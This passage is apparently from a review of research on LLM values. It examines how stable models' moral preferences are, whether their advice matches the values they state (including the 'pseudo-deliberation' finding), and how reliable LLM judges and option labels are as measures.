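The models' preferences mostly kept the same direction but changed in strength. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, Gemini's preference for fairness rose from 0.03 to 0.18 between the first and last steps. Some change is desirable, because circumstances can justify a different choice without a change in values, as when someone who cares about honesty hands over the wallet at knifepoint.

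Wu and colleagues conclude that models don't rely on stable moral principles, partly because some of their preferences seem to form a cycle, but the figures for GPT-4o and Qwen-Plus don't show one. GPT-4o chose care over sanctity 61% of the time, sanctity over fairness 56%, and care over fairness 53%, which ranks care first, sanctity second and fairness third. A cycle would require fairness to beat care. In Qwen-Plus, which Wu and colleagues consider a more compelling case, care and fairness tied at 50%.

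### Whether advice follows stated values

Asking a model for open-ended advice avoids the problem of missing options. Mahajan and colleagues cite *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that models shifted from "protective" values to "personal" ones when they no longer had to choose between two options. A designer who tested an adviser only with forced choices might therefore expect it to be more cautious with Mira than it is.

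*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares models' stated values with their advice in 4,941 situations. For each situation, a model stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice, either immediately or after reasoning in four steps, and a judge identified the values in it. The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values in a sample of 500 situations, on a scale from 0 to 1, where random labels would score about 0.30.

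| | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning first made the match between values and conduct worse in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring a model's conduct into line with its values.

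The measure may overstate the gap because it counts any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral. Suppose a model marks self-direction, tradition, benevolence and security as values to encourage for Mira, then writes about only the first two. The measure counts two mismatches, even though the advice contains nothing against benevolence or security. Advice written after a round of reasoning may well concentrate on fewer values.

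Rakshit and colleagues also found that GPT-4o often considered power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. They suggest that training may favour socially acceptable answers. But good reasoning often involves considering something and setting it aside. A model advising the official who was offered a bribe, for example, should consider the appeal of the money and then give it no weight. The lower scores show that reasoning moved the advice further from the model's initial ratings, but those ratings may have been hasty, so the advice did not necessarily get worse.

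### How reliable the judges are

Most large studies of models' free-form answers use an LLM judge to score the values expressed in them. Zhang and colleagues had three students rate 150 of the answers that GPT-4o had judged. GPT-4o's ratings of how strongly an answer expressed a value correlated with the students' ratings at 0.75, almost as closely as the students' ratings correlated with one another (0.76). All 150 answers came from the six older models in the study, so no human checked GPT-4o's ratings of the four newer models, which include GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

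GPT-4o's ratings could also be consistently too high or too low in one setting despite a high correlation with the students' ratings. Suppose that GPT-4o rates tradition one point too high whenever it reads a long piece of advice, but rates the short questionnaire explanations correctly. Its ratings of the advice could still correlate perfectly with the students', because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. But tradition would appear to rise by almost a point between the questionnaire and the dilemmas, which is more than the rise Zhang and colleagues report. Comparing the average human and GPT-4o ratings for each value in both settings would reveal such an error.

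Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's ratings of the questionnaire answers correlated at 0.87 with the scores the models gave themselves. This is weaker support than it seems, because the models wrote their explanations to justify those scores.

Rakshit and colleagues' judge was less reliable. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was about 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Two people agreed with each other at 0.75 when deciding whether a value was present and at 0.81 when they also labelled the advice's stance towards it. The judge's mistakes would therefore lower the score of even a model whose advice followed its stated values perfectly.

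Forced choices need no judge of this kind, but the options still need labels for the values they express. Wu and colleagues had three models label them and used the majority label. GPT-4o-mini labelled 5,402 of the roughly 33,000 actions as expressing conformity, while DeepSeek-V3 labelled 3,679. Huang and colleagues had their options written to express particular values, and two experts who checked 50 questions identified the intended action 91.3% of the time. Even so, an option can clearly express tradition and still be bad advice, and a model's rejection of such an option is weak evidence of how much weight the model gives to tradition.
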